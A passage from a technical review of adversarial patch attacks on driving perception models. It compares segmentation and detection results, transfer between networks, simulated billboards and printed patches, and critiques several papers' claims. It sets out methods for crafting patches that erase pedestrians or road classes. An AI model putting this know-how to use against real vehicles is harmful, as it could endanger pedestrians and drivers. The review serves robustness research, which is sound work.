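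| | Universal | 0.76 → 0.73 | 0.85 → 0.70 | 0.89 → 0.88 |
| Erase cars | Per-image | 0.86 → 0.45 | 0.86 → 0.44 | 0.90 → 0.30 |

With per-image patches, ICNet still segments most of the road but loses nearly all of the sidewalk, while BiSeNet loses the road and keeps more of the sidewalk than ICNet. DDRNet is the most robust of the three against untargeted patches with EOT, but three of the four per-image attacks succeed most completely against it. A model's score against an untargeted patch is therefore a poor predictor of which classes an attacker could remove.

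Universal attacks, which use one fixed pattern for every image, are much weaker. Pedestrians stand in different places in each image, so the pattern would have to erase them wherever they are, and their IoU on DDRNet falls by only one point. The team considered only one universal attack successful, which was changing road to sidewalk on DDRNet. It probably helps that road occupies much the same part of every image taken from a car. The starting scores in the two kinds of test differ, especially for pedestrians, so the falls are only roughly comparable.

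### Can a patch produce any output it likes?

Kontár and Horváth (2022), in *On the Feasibility and Generality of Patch-Based Adversarial Attacks*, studied how freely an attacker can choose the output. They placed patches on the objects under attack and optimised each patch on a single image towards a target map, often drawn by hand. Their Cityscapes models were MobileNetV3 and DeepLabV3 with an 18-layer backbone. In one example, a 2 × 2 pixel patch on a parked car's headlight changed the class of 7,461 pixels. In others, they aimed to remove a pedestrian from the output or add an imaginary wall across the road. These are selected examples, reported without mIoU, so they show that such attacks are possible but not how often they work.

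Changing many pixels is different from controlling them. With 19 classes, a region of $n$ pixels has $19^n$ possible label maps. Kontár and Horváth compared that number with the complexity of the network. A network built from ReLU units, which pass positive values unchanged and set negative ones to zero, behaves as a linear function within each of many separate regions of its input space. Published formulas limit how many such regions a network can have. Assuming that each region yields at most one label map, they calculated the largest square in which a patch could produce every possible map:

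| Patch size | MobileNetV3 | DeepLabV3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 13 × 13 | 21 × 21 |
| 5 × 5 | 31 × 31 | 51 × 51 |
| 10 × 10 | 51 × 51 | 99 × 99 |
| 20 × 20 | 85 × 85 | 194 × 194 |

A 21 × 21 square has 441 pixels, far fewer than the 7,461 that the headlight patch changed. The researchers conclude that patches cannot produce arbitrary output over the whole area they affect.

The assumption behind the table is false, because the winning class can change within a linear region. For example, if one class has the score $x$ and another has $1 - x$, both scores are linear, but the winner switches at $x = 0.5$. The conclusion still holds, and a simpler count shows this without any assumption about the network. A colour patch of 2 × 2 pixels holds 12 numbers, each with 256 possible values in an ordinary image file, so there are $256^{12}$, or about $8 \times 10^{28}$, different patches. On a given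 image, each patch produces one label map. A region of 23 pixels already has about $2.6 \times 10^{29}$ possible maps, so the patch can't produce all of them.

By this count, an attacker can freely choose the labels of at most 5.6 output pixels for every pixel of the patch. This limit is tight for a very small patch, but for one of 300 × 600 pixels it allows about a million output pixels, almost half of a Cityscapes image, and so rules out very little. The difficulty Rossolini's team had with targeted attacks must therefore have other causes.

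The limit also does not determine how far a patch can lower mIoU. An untargeted attack can use any of the many maps that give each pixel a wrong label. Even removing a pedestrian requires only one of an enormous number of suitable maps. Kontár and Horváth likewise caution that a patch that cannot produce every map may still hide a person.

### Newer models, including transformers

Most of the models in the 2022 studies were convolutional networks designed for speed. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) reports that transformer models have since become mainstream for segmentation in automated driving and calls their robustness an open problem. Patch results on Cityscapes since 2022 cover only one transformer, SegFormer, and give conflicting impressions of its robustness.

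*Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* tested patches that covered 1.9% of the image, each trained on the model it attacked. They lowered SegFormer's score from 0.81 to 0.45 and BiSeNetV2's from 0.68 to 0.30, but ICNet's only from 0.66 to 0.62. In *OmniPatch*, a patch of the same size lowered SegFormer's score only from 0.743 to 0.678, although SegFormer was one of the two models used to train it.

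Differences between the attacks could explain this. The first team optimised a patch for SegFormer alone and kept it at the centre of the image. *OmniPatch* describes one patch trained first on SegFormer and then on SegFormer together with PIDNet-S, a small convolutional model, under random scaling, rotation and shifts. That patch has to work against both networks. The *OmniPatch* team also had to shrink the images for SegFormer to save memory, which probably explains the model's lower clean score.

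The results include only one transformer, SegFormer, which is too few to show whether attention makes segmentation models easier or harder to attack. *OmniPatch* assumes that attention makes transformers much more vulnerable to patches than convolutional networks, but in its own results the convolutional PIDNet-S lost 13.5 points relative to a random patch, about twice as much as SegFormer. In the 2025 results, SegFormer fell further than most of the convolutional models but less than BiSeNetV2.

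Placement also affects the damage. *OmniPatch* places the patch on or near pixels of the class SegFormer is least certain about, which is "pole" on Cityscapes. This worked better than a central or random position. Its patch lowered PIDNet-S's score to 0.730, compared with 0.779 for the earlier team's central patch, which was trained on PIDNet-S alone. Scores for central patches may therefore understate the damage possible when an attacker can choose the position.

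### Is segmentation harder to corrupt than detection?

Nesti's team base their claim partly on tests in the simulator and with a printed poster, where the effects were small. On Cityscapes, whether the claim holds depends on which detection result is used for comparison.

Nesti's fixed patches, covering 3.8% of a Cityscapes image, lowered ICNet's score by 22 points relative to a random patch, DDRNet's by 29, BiSeNet's by 40 and PSPNet's by 73. The closest detection result is for the universal corner patch of Saha and colleagues, which also stayed in one place and lowered YOLOv2's score by about 20 points while covering just under 6% of the image. The segmentation models were therefore no harder to damage than the detector, even with a smaller patch. The comparison is imperfect because Saha's patch did not overlap the objects and targeted one class at a time, while Nesti's was in the middle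 of the street and targeted every class.

Moving patches give more support to the claim. Lee and Kolter's patch removed three quarters of YOLOv3's mAP on COCO, although it had to work across the whole image. The largest moving patch only had to work near the centre, and it removed 30% of DDRNet's mIoU, 43% of ICNet's and 66% of BiSeNet's, relative to the random-patch scores in the later Pisa study. However, Lee and Kolter also counted false boxes on the patch itself, whereas Rossolini's team ignored errors there. PSPNet doesn't fit the claim under either condition, as it lost nearly all of its score.

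Segmentation models fail almost completely when faint noise covers the whole image, because no pixel is then far from the attack. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) reports that a noise attack called CosPGD brought nearly every tested model close to 0 mIoU on Cityscapes. Mask2Former, a transformer model, looked slightly more robust than the others after 20 steps of a standard noise attack, but after 40 steps on ADE20K, a dataset of varied everyday scenes, it scored 0.35% against SegFormer's 3.8%. The higher scores of ICNet and DDRNet under a patch are therefore better explained by how little of the image the patch affects than by any inherent robustness in segmentation models.

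## Whether the damage carries over to other models and to real scenes

In most of the tests described so far, the attacker optimised the patch with the weights of the model under test and pasted it into the image file. On a real street, an attacker may not know which network a car runs, and the camera will capture the patch at an angle and in whatever light there is.

### Seven segmentation models, seven patches

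*Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* contains the fullest transfer test on Cityscapes. The researchers made one 200 × 200 pixel patch for each of six convolutional networks (three sizes of PIDNet, ICNet and two versions of BiSeNet) and one for the transformer SegFormer. They rescaled every training image by a random factor between 0.5 and 2, cropped it to 1024 × 1024 pixels, sometimes flipped it, and only then pasted the patch at the centre. The patch never changed size, angle or brightness.

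They then ran all seven models on the 500 validation images with each patch. The top row of the table gives each model's mIoU, as a percentage, with a random patch. The other rows give the change from that score in points.

| Patch trained on | PIDNet-L | PIDNet-M | PIDNet-S | ICNet | BiSeNetV1 | BiSeNetV2 | SegFormer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random patch) | 89.96 | 86.19 | 86.52 | 65.55 | 71.10 | 68.44 | 81.18 |
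| PIDNet-L | **−10.82** | −0.06 | −0.19 | 0.00 | +0.08 | +0.05 | −0.17 |
| PIDNet-M | −0.14 | **−13.03** | −0.23 | −0.07 | +0.10 | +0.02 | −0.13 |
| PIDNet-S | −0.12 | −0.04 | **−8.61** | −0.09 | +0.10 | +0.04 | −0.13 |
| ICNet | −0.03 | −0.03 | −0.04 | **−3.51** | +0.05 | +0.05 | −0.09 |
| BiSeNetV1 | −0.02 | −0.06 | −0.10 | −0.02 | **−6.05** | 0.00 | −0.21 |
| BiSeNetV2 | −0.04 | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.02 | +0.07 | **−38.53** | −0.07 |
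| SegFormer | +0.01 | +0.05 | 0.00 | −0.17 | +0.25 | +0.14 | **−36.27** |

The patches barely change the scores of models they weren't made for. The largest fall is 0.23 points and the largest rise is 0.25, and both look like noise. The researchers conclude that a patch is of practical use only against the model it was made for.

Some of these patches do little damage even to their own models. The ICNet patch lowers ICNet's score by only 3.5 points, whereas the Pisa group lowered it by 14 points with a moving patch of about the same area. But the BiSeNetV2 and SegFormer patches ruin their own models and still don't affect the other six, so weak attacks can't fully explain why the damage doesn't carry over.

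The three PIDNets share a design and differ mainly in size, yet a patch made for one doesn't work on the others. This may be because they have different weaknesses. During training, the scores for road and sidewalk fell sharply on the large and small versions but less on the medium one, while the score for vegetation held up on all three.

The patches carried over to new images from the validation cities, which don't appear in the training set. They also worked on full-width test images, although they were trained on square crops. The researchers credit expectation over transformation (EOT) for this, but they didn't train a patch without it for comparison.

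### Detectors that share a weakness

Patches against person detectors transfer far better. Cao and colleagues' P3A (Powerful and Practical Patch Attack) takes the ten boxes with the highest person confidence and multiplies each box's confidence by its IoU with the largest person in the image. It optimises the patch to lower the highest of these products, so a box stops mattering once either its confidence or its IoU is low.

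They trained each patch on a single detector, using pedestrian photographs from INRIA-Person, and tested it on eight other datasets, seven of them recorded from cars. The table shows mAP averaged over those eight datasets for patches trained on YOLOv2. As in their other tests, the clean score is 100 by definition.

| Detector under test | Random patch | AdvPatch (2019) | P3A |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 (used for training) | 81.7 | 76.3 | 12.8 |
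| YOLOv3 | 87.6 | 78.5 | 16.5 |
| YOLOv4 | 86.8 | 85.5 | 55.1 |
| YOLOv5 | 83.2 | 80.7 | 56.4 |
| Faster R-CNN | 82.5 | 74.7 | 27.0 |
| SSD | 84.0 | 80.8 | 35.6 |

P3A lowers YOLOv3's score by 71 points more than a random patch does, a slightly larger gap than on YOLOv2. The transfer looks weaker under PASR, the share of images in which a person goes completely undetected. P3A beats the random patch by 55 points on YOLOv2, but by only 13 on YOLOv4 and 24 on Faster R-CNN.

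AdvPatch does badly on Cao's eight datasets, even against YOLOv2, the detector it was made for. It left YOLOv2 with an mAP of 76.3 on those datasets, compared with 5.7 in tests by Yan and colleagues on INRIA-Person. The two teams may have prepared the patch differently, but changing the photographs can evidently weaken an attack as much as changing the model. Cao's team blame resolution, because pedestrians fill much less of the frame in driving images. During training they therefore padded half of the images to 1920 × 1920 pixels, which keeps a person the same size in pixels but makes them a smaller part of the picture.

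Yan's team tested TriPatch on every pairing of eight detectors. Their table's header and their text differ on which axis shows the detector under attack. The text is probably right, because under its labeling five of the eight detectors are hurt most by their own patch on INRIA-Person, compared with one under the header's. With the text's labeling, Faster R-CNN scores 28.4 with its own patch and between 32 and 44 with patches made for other detectors, while YOLOv8 scores 7.4 with its own and between 12 and 21 with the others. Even a patch made for a different detector removes more than half of the nominal score in every pairing.

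### Is it the task?

Patches can transfer between segmentation models as well as between detectors. *OmniPatch* (2026) trained a patch on two models, and it also damaged four other segmentation models. This shows that segmentation patches can transfer when the attacker trains on more than one model, though the damage, 7 to 15 points, was less than P3A's.

P3A needed only one detector, but it uses techniques from T-SEA that imitate training on several. During training, the attacker varies the images, randomly disturbs the detector's internal layers, and cuts pieces out of the patch. A pattern that depends on a quirk of one network is unlikely to keep working under these changes. The patches in *Cross-Model Transferability* were trained without them, so each could exploit the peculiarities of a single fixed network.

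Placement probably matters at least as much. P3A and TriPatch are placed on the person, so they change pixels that any detector needs to find that person. Covering part of the body does some damage by itself, and Cao's random patches lowered each detector's score by 12 to 20 points. The segmentation patch is in the middle of the image, while most of the pixels that count toward the score are elsewhere and unchanged. DPatch was placed in a corner and seemed to transfer between detectors, but it doesn't settle how much placement matters because its pixel values were never clipped.

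The detection attacks also have the narrower aim of making the network less sure of one class, "person", which all the detectors have learned. An untargeted segmentation patch pushes pixels of 19 classes toward whatever wrong label is easiest to reach, and that label may differ between networks.

None of these experiments changes only the task. A fair comparison would put the same square patch on pedestrians' chests in both cases, train it on one detector and one segmentation model, and score only the pedestrian boxes or pixels. Until someone does that, the attacker's training method, the patch's position and the single class together explain the gap better than any immunity of segmentation models.

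### Fitting the patch to one street corner

To test patches under more realistic viewing conditions, Nesti and colleagues put billboards into a town in the CARLA simulator. As a car approaches a billboard, the billboard's size, position and perspective change in the camera image. EOT shifts and rescales the patch at random, so it optimizes the patch partly for views that never occur and doesn't reproduce perspective.

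Their scene-specific attack uses the actual geometry instead. Let $(a, b)$ be a point on the billboard, in metres. The simulator supplies the rotation $R$ and shift $t$ that convert billboard coordinates to camera coordinates, along with a matrix $K$ that holds the camera's focal length and image centre. The point appears at pixel $(u, v)$, given by

$$s \begin{pmatrix} u \\ v \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = K \left( R \begin{pmatrix} a \\ b \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} + t \right),$$

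where $s$ is its depth in front of the camera. With this formula the attacker can warp the patch onto the billboard correctly in every training image. Only brightness, contrast and noise still vary at random.

Before the attack, the team briefly retrained the models on images from the CARLA simulator. They collected 150 training images at each of three street corners. The finished patch has 150 × 300 pixels and represents a billboard of 3.75 × 7.5 metres. The team loaded it into the simulator, which rendered the billboard like any other object, and scored the models on 100 further views.

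Rossolini and colleagues later repeated the experiment with two billboards of that size at each corner. The table shows how many points of mIoU each model lost compared with random patches. The CARLA figures are averages over the three corners, and the Cityscapes rows use a patch with the same number of pixels.

| Test | Attack | ICNet | BiSeNet | DDRNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, one patch | Without EOT | 16 | 24 | 18 |
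| | EOT | 12 | 18 | 8 |
| CARLA, one billboard | Without EOT | 0 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| | EOT | 3.0 | 3.7 | 7.3 |
| | Scene-specific | 3.3 | 5.7 | 8.0 |
| CARLA, two billboards | EOT | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| | Scene-specific | 5.7 | 6.7 | 9.3 |

The patches made without EOT did the most damage on Cityscapes but essentially none in the simulator, where they never lowered a model's score by more than two points beyond what a random patch did. Nesti's team conclude that such patches are a poor test of a model's practical robustness, and these results support that conclusion.

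In the printed scores for one billboard, the scene-specific attack, which uses exact geometry, beats EOT for four of the nine combinations of model and corner, ties for four and loses for one. That is a smaller advantage than the team suggest when they write that it wins for almost all combinations. With two billboards, it wins for all nine. The damage also varies a lot between corners, which the averages don't show. BiSeNet lost 13 points at one corner and two at each of the others.

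The method also requires the model's weights, access to a billboard, pictures of it from many positions, and the camera geometry for each picture. CARLA can import real street maps, but someone still has to model the surroundings by hand. Neither study tested the scene-specific attack outside the simulator.

### Printed patches

To test a patch on a real street, the Pisa group drove around their city with a dashboard camera, collected 1,000 images, and used them to train an EOT patch against ICNet. They printed the patch as a 1 × 2 metre poster, about a fourteenth the area of the simulated billboard. The poster changed the labels over a noticeable area around it, whereas a random poster did not, and the effect grew as the car came closer. Distant parts of the scene kept their labels. The group reported no mIoU for this test. The network's internal activations were less extreme than with digital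 patches.

Cao's team printed their patch, P3A, on A4 paper and fixed it to the chest of a person standing still. A car drove toward the person at about 7 km/h from 20 metres away while a phone inside filmed. YOLOv4-tiny detected the person with over 90% confidence when the paper was blank. When the paper carried P3A, the detector failed to detect the person for the last four metres, a gap of 2.3 seconds. The longest gap was 0.4 seconds with AdvPatch and 0.3 seconds with T-SEA.

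They concentrate on close range because they consider attacks that succeed further away unlikely to be dangerous. That may be true at 7 km/h, but a car at 50 km/h covers four metres in less than a third of a second. Its detector has to find the pedestrian much earlier, so an attacker would need to hide the pedestrian at a distance.

TriPatch's physical test used even shorter distances. Yan's team photographed volunteers wearing a patch 24 cm square, from 0.5 to 1.5 metres away and at up to 30 degrees to either side, with 20 trials for each combination of distance and angle. They report high success rates, particularly from the front. These distances might be realistic for a camera at a door, but not for one on a car.

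### Thousands of real road signs

Printed tests are realistic but small. Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2023), in *REAP*, tried to get both realism and scale by rendering digital patches onto 14,651 road signs in real street photographs. For each sign, they worked out a perspective transformation from four points on its outline, and a lighting correction from its colours. If $P$ is the patch, the camera sees

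$$P_{\text{relit}} = \alpha P + \beta,$$

where $\beta$ is roughly how bright black looks on that sign and $\alpha$ is the contrast between dark and light. On a sign in the shade with $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.4$, a white pixel in the patch appears as 0.5, a middling grey. The team checked the method against 44 pairs of photographs of real signs with and without a printed patch. The rendered colours were off by about 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1.

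They attacked three detectors: Faster R-CNN, the single-stage YOLOF, and DINO, a transformer. The attacker knew the weights and made one patch for each class of sign. For comparison, they also ran the attack on a simple benchmark, like those in earlier papers, that pastes one clean drawing of each sign onto random backgrounds. The table gives the percentage of previously detected signs that the detector missed or misclassified with the patch, with signs grouped into 11 shapes and sizes.

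| Patch | Faster R-CNN: simple | Realistic | YOLOF: simple | Realistic | DINO: simple | Realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 inches | 73.1 | 39.2 | 88.6 | 38.9 | 56.9 | 28.0 |
| 10 × 20 inches | 88.3 | 56.1 | 91.1 | 52.8 | 72.6 | 38.4 |
| Two of 10 × 20 inches | 99.6 | 82.0 | 100.0 | 86.1 | 96.4 | 83.5 |

The smallest patch fails on most signs, but the largest works on more than four in five, so Hingun and colleagues' conclusion that existing attacks fail on most signs does not hold for the largest patch. They also write that clearly visible patches fool an undefended detector on fewer than 28% of signs, but no realistic figure in the table is below 28.0%. That claim fits the smallest patch better on a harder version of the benchmark with 100 sign classes, where the patch raised the share of signs missed or misclassified by 11 to 18 percentage points. The largest patch raised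 it by 46 to 54 points.

They object that anyone would notice the largest patch. It would cover more than a third of a 36-inch stop sign, and some of its success must come from hiding the sign. They report no random-patch baseline, so we can't tell how much.

Lighting mattered more than perspective. Without the lighting correction, the mAP of Faster R-CNN under attack fell by a further 15 points and that of YOLOF by 17. A pasted patch keeps its full contrast even in a dim scene, an advantage no printed patch has. Saha's corner patch on VOC and the Pisa group's patches on Cityscapes had the same advantage.

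Sign classes that were easy to attack in the simple benchmark were not reliably easy to attack in the realistic test, so scaling down the benchmark's inflated figures would not correct them.

REAP may understate what an attacker could do now, because Hingun's team used two attacks from 2018 and gave the attacker 50 images per class, or only five in the 100-class version. Cao's comparison of AdvPatch with P3A shows how much the effects of an old patch and a new one can differ on the same images. Hingun's team also found that training a detector on patched signs protects it well against small patches. Even after such training, YOLOF missed or misclassified 58% of the signs carrying the largest patch in the 100-class version.

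### From a benchmark drop to a deployed system

A large drop in score on VOC or Cityscapes shows that some printable-looking pattern can badly disrupt a particular network when the attacker has its weights and controls the pixels exactly. This matters for networks whose weights are public, but it gives little idea of how much damage the same patch would do on a road. A fixed patch lowered DDRNet's score by 18 points on Cityscapes, but patches made in the same way lowered it by only 0.3 points when they appeared on a simulated billboard.

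Cityscapes results don't reliably show which model will be most robust in other scenes. Among the three real-time models, DDRNet lost the least to a moving patch on Cityscapes but the most to a single billboard in CARLA. Retraining on CARLA images and the choice of only three street corners may have contributed to this reversal.

The drop can also be larger than on the benchmark. At one of the corners, the scene-specific billboard lowered DDRNet's score by 13 points, compared with 8 for the moving patch on Cityscapes. An attacker can do more damage by designing a patch for one place than for every place, and a car may come close enough for the patch to fill much of the view.

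Segmentation results for a patch trained on a single model are almost useless for predicting how the patch would affect a deployed network other than the one tested. Results for patches worn by pedestrians are more informative, because those patches often work on detectors they were not trained on. But whether a car would hit someone also depends on how far away the person is when the detector misses them and how long it keeps missing them, and mAP and mIoU measure neither.

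## A patch trained on the backbone's features, without knowing the task

The attacks on detectors and segmentation models described so far optimised a task-specific loss, such as a detector's penalty for wrong boxes or the cross-entropy at each pixel. Labarbarie and colleagues' 2022 "carpet-bombing" patch is instead trained only to change the features that a network's backbone computes. In their tests, it reduced the score of an ImageNet classifier by 99%, a Cityscapes segmentation model by 38% and a Pascal VOC detector by 19%. The three tests differed in too many other ways for these percentages to rank the tasks by robustness.

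### From a task loss to a feature distance

The starting point was a family of faint-noise attacks that try to work on several models at once. They maximise two terms together:

$$\arg\max_{\delta} \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(F, x, y, \delta) + \eta\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{feature}}(F, x, \delta).$$

Here $F$ is the whole network, $y$ the true label, $\delta$ the noise and $\eta$ a weight. The task term rises as the output gets worse, and the feature term rises as the network's internal features move away from their clean values. Patch attacks had normally kept only the task term. Labarbarie's team kept only the feature term, and computed it on the encoder $f$ alone:

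$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{feature}} = \sum_{l \in \mathbb{L}} \sum_{k} \left\| \left( f_l(x')_k - f_l(x)_k \right) \odot m_l \right\|_2.$$

In this formula, $x'$ is the patched image, $\mathbb{L}$ is the set of layers under attack, and $f_l(x)_k$ is the $k$-th channel of layer $l$, a grid with one number at each position. The mask $m_l$ is 0 at positions beneath the patch and 1 everywhere else, the reverse of the mask used for pasting. Without $m_l$, the optimiser could raise the sum just by producing unusual features beneath the patch.

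The formula uses neither the label $y$ nor the task head. To update the patch, the attacker runs the encoder on the clean and patched images, measures the distance between their features, and changes the patch's pixels to increase that distance. The attacker therefore needs the encoder's weights and some images, but no annotations.

If $\Delta_k$ is the masked difference in channel $k$, the gradient of its norm is $\Delta_k / \|\Delta_k\|_2$, which has length 1 however large the difference is. Every channel therefore contributes equally to the gradient at the features, whereas with squared distances the channels that had already moved furthest would dominate. The distance also has no upper limit, and moving one channel from 10 to 20 adds as much to it as moving ten channels from 0 to 1. The optimiser may therefore keep pushing a few responsive channels long after the head has failed. A large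 distance also doesn't guarantee an error, because the head may give little weight to the channels that moved.

By default, the team started from a black patch and updated it ten times in a row on each image. For segmentation they switched to the Adam optimiser, following the settings of Nesti's team in Pisa, so the optimiser is unlikely to explain why their rerun of the Pisa attack did less damage to BiSeNet than the original.

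### Three tasks

For comparison, the team tested a task-specific patch on each network: Brown's attack on the classifier, Saha's universal blindness attack on the detector, and the Pisa attack on the segmentation model. The table gives each score as a percentage, followed by the share of the clean score that each patch removed.

| Score | Clean | Task-specific patch | Feature patch | Loss, task-specific | Loss, feature patch |
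|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | 76.06 | 0.17 | 0.69 | 99.8% | 99.1% |
| VOC mAP | 72.77 | 52.29 | 59.04 | 28.1% | 18.9% |
| Cityscapes mIoU | 69.00 | 44.59 | 43.11 | 35.4% | 37.5% |
| Cityscapes mean accuracy | 78.00 | 54.54 | 54.81 | 30.1% | 29.7% |

Comparing the two patches within a row is fairly safe, since the network and the score stay the same. On ImageNet, both patches bring the classifier's accuracy close to the roughly 0.1% it would get by giving the same answer to every image, since there are 1,000 classes. The difference between 0.17% and 0.69% therefore means little.

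On VOC, the feature patch lowers the detection score by 13.7 points, about two thirds of the 20.5-point drop from the task-specific patch. Not knowing the task may explain only part of the gap. If Labarbarie's team kept Saha's procedure of training one patch per class, their detection row also compares twenty class-specific patches with a single patch used for all classes.

The feature patch looks strongest on Cityscapes, where it lowers mIoU slightly more than the attack designed for segmentation. The paper calls the two attacks similar, which is true in this test. But the original Pisa attack, which was made with knowledge of the task, lowered BiSeNet's score by 64 points with a fixed patch of the same size, so the feature patch's 26-point drop is only about 40% as large.

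The table has no row for a random patch, but other teams' results partly fill the gap. In Saha's tests, a white or random square in the corner did not lower YOLOv2's score. In Rossolini's, a random patch of this size lowered BiSeNet's score by about 4 points. These results suggest that the optimised pattern accounts for nearly all of the damage to the detector and about 22 of the 26 points lost on Cityscapes.

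The paper also notes that a single patch could fool several networks built on the same encoder. That follows naturally from the formula, but the experiments don't test it, because the team made a new patch for each network and none of the three patches had to work on two tasks.

### Patches trained on the wrong photographs

The feature loss needs no annotations, so the attacker can train a patch on any photographs. Labarbarie's team also trained patches on images from a different dataset than the one the network was built for.

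| Network | Clean | Patch from ImageNet | Patch from VOC | Patch from Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, tested on ImageNet | 76.06 | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| YOLOv2, tested on VOC | 72.77 | 64.33 | 59.04 | 63.10 |

The classifier fails whichever photographs the attacker used to train the patch. Its accuracy is slightly lower with the two patches trained on other datasets than with the ImageNet patch, but on 10,000 test images, 0.69% and 0.26% are 69 and 26 correct answers, too few to rank the patches.

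The detector is more informative because its scores stay well above zero. The ImageNet patch lowers mAP by 8.4 points and the Cityscapes patch by 9.7, compared with 13.7 for the patch trained on VOC images. Training on images from another dataset therefore weakens the attack by 30 to 40%. The paper describes the drop in mAP as significant whatever the training images, which is fair, but the choice of images clearly matters. It reports no such test for segmentation.

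### Patch against noise

Feature-based noise often works on models the attacker has never seen, and the team had hoped to combine this advantage with the practicality of a patch. They optimised both universal noise and a universal patch to disturb the last stage of ResNet-50, then tried them on the smaller ResNet-18.

| Attack | Accuracy of ResNet-50 (attacked) | Accuracy of ResNet-18 (unseen) |
|---|---|---|
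| None | 76.06 | 70.14 |
| Noise | 16.13 | 33.19 |
| Patch | 0.69 | 62.99 |

The noise does 62% as much damage on ResNet-18 as on ResNet-50. The patch does less than 10% as much, a fall of 7 points instead of 75. The noise's effect on ResNet-50 depends on how much change the attacker allows at each pixel, but that doesn't affect the main contrast, since the noise did less harm than the patch to ResNet-50, the model it was made for, and far more to ResNet-18.

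The patch failed to transfer between the two networks even though both classify ImageNet photographs. This attacker needs the encoder's weights. *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* also found that patches trained with ordinary task losses failed to transfer between models on Cityscapes.

To find the reason, Labarbarie's team recorded which fifty channels changed most in each of 1,000 images. With the patch, only about 13% of the channels ever reached the top fifty, and 4.5% did so in at least half of the images. With noise, nearly all channels reached it at least once, but only 0.7% did so in half of the images. The last stage of ResNet-50 has 2,048 channels, so 4.5% is about 92. At most 100 channels could be in the top fifty for half of the images, so the patch most affects almost the same set every time. It also changes the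 features about eight times as much as the noise does.

The particular channels that noise disturbs don't seem to explain why it transfers. The team trained a patch to disturb only the channels that noise normally disturbs most, and noise to disturb only the patch's. This worked for the patch, which moved those channels about ten times as far as before, but not for the noise. Both attacks became weaker on ResNet-50, and neither fooled ResNet-18 any better. The team then looked at where in the feature map the disturbance lies, and found that the patch's effect stays mostly near the patch.

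### Why the three losses don't rank the tasks

The three tests differ in much more than the task:

| | Classification | Detection | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | ResNet-50 | Darknet-19, inside YOLOv2 | Context Path of BiSeNet |
| Layers attacked | Last stage | Last layer | Last two layers |
| Patch size in pixels | 50 × 50 | 100 × 100 | 300 × 600 |
| Share of the image | 3.8 to 5.0% | 5.8% | 8.6% |
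| Position | Top-left corner | Top-left corner | Centre |
| Left out of the score | Nothing | Boxes on the patch; images with objects under it | Pixels under the patch |

(The first share depends on whether ResNet-50 received the full 256-pixel image or the customary 224-pixel crop.)

ResNet-50 might be easier to disturb than Darknet-19, regardless of the head. The segmentation patch also covers a 50% larger share of its image than the detection patch, and it lies in the middle of the street, near many of the things the benchmark scores. The detection patch lies in a corner free of objects, and the false boxes it attracts don't count.

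Converting the scores to relative losses doesn't put them on a common scale either. Suppose a patch ruins the same fifth of the scene for a detector and a segmentation model that were both perfect before. The detector loses a fifth of its objects, and its AP falls to 0.8. The segmentation model loses a fifth of the pixels of each class and, if the errors fall evenly, each class gains the same number of wrong pixels from the others. Its IoU is then

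$$\frac{0.8}{0.8 + 0.2 + 0.2} \approx 0.67.$$

The same damage lowers one score by 20% and the other by 33%. Mean accuracy, which ignores the wrongly gained pixels, would also fall by 20%. In the actual Cityscapes test, mean accuracy fell by 30% and mIoU by 38%, so using mean accuracy instead of mIoU removes about two fifths of the gap between segmentation and detection. The larger patch could account for much of the rest. These figures are compatible with the two tasks being equally fragile, but don't show that they are.

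Classification is even harder to place on the scale, because a classifier gives one answer for the whole image, either right or wrong, while a detector can miss a dog in one corner and still detect a sofa in another.

The results show that an attacker can do serious damage to all three kinds of network without using the task's labels, head or loss. In the detection test, though, the patch targets the encoder inside the detector, and anyone who has those weights would probably have the head too. The team's fine-tuning experiment suggests that an attacker with only the public ImageNet version of Darknet-19 would do much less damage. The threat is more realistic where many products use the same public encoder without changing its weights.

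### A fair comparison between tasks

To find out how much the task itself matters, an experiment would have to hold the following fixed:

1. The backbone, with identical frozen weights and a separate head for each task.
2. The images. The segmentation photographs of VOC 2012 would do, because they also come with boxes, and the boxes show which classes are present.
3. The patch, pixel for pixel, in the same place and touching none of the objects that count.
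4. The treatment of errors on the patch, which should count for every task or for none.
5. The unit of damage. One could ask of each object whether the classifier still names its class, whether the detector still boxes it, and whether most of its pixels keep their label.

Each task would also need its own random-patch score and task-specific patch, to show how much damage was possible. The experiment would be worth repeating on a few other backbones, because a single one could be unusual.

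Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, come closest to this kind of attack, but they used faint noise instead of a patch and did not test a detector. Their backbone is DINOv2, a transformer that Meta trained without labels and that many systems reuse. They froze it and trained one head for classification and one for segmentation, both on Pascal VOC. The noise differs for each image but always has a signal-to-noise ratio of 40 decibels, which means a typical change of 1% of the brightness range per pixel.

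DINOv2 cuts an image into small tiles and computes a vector for each tile, plus one summary vector for the whole image. The feature attack subtracts the average vector over a set of training images from both the clean and attacked vectors, then lowers the cosine similarity between the two. Unlike the 2022 distance, cosine similarity depends only on direction, so making a vector longer does not improve the attack's objective. The table shows classification accuracy and mIoU for two sizes of the backbone.

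| Attack | Small: accuracy | Small: mIoU | Base: accuracy | Base: mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3 | 81.4 | 97.0 | 80.8 |
| Features: tile vectors | 0.1 | 11.6 | 0.0 | 7.5 |
| Features: summary vector | 7.9 | 19.2 | 11.8 | 23.5 |
| Classification loss | 0.0 | 19.8 | 0.0 | 14.1 |
| Segmentation loss | 40.6 | 9.2 | 43.9 | 8.9 |

Pulfer and colleagues rate a feature attack by its relative efficiency,

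$$\eta = 100 \times \frac{s_{\text{feature}} - s_{\text{clean}}}{s_{\text{specific}} - s_{\text{clean}}},$$

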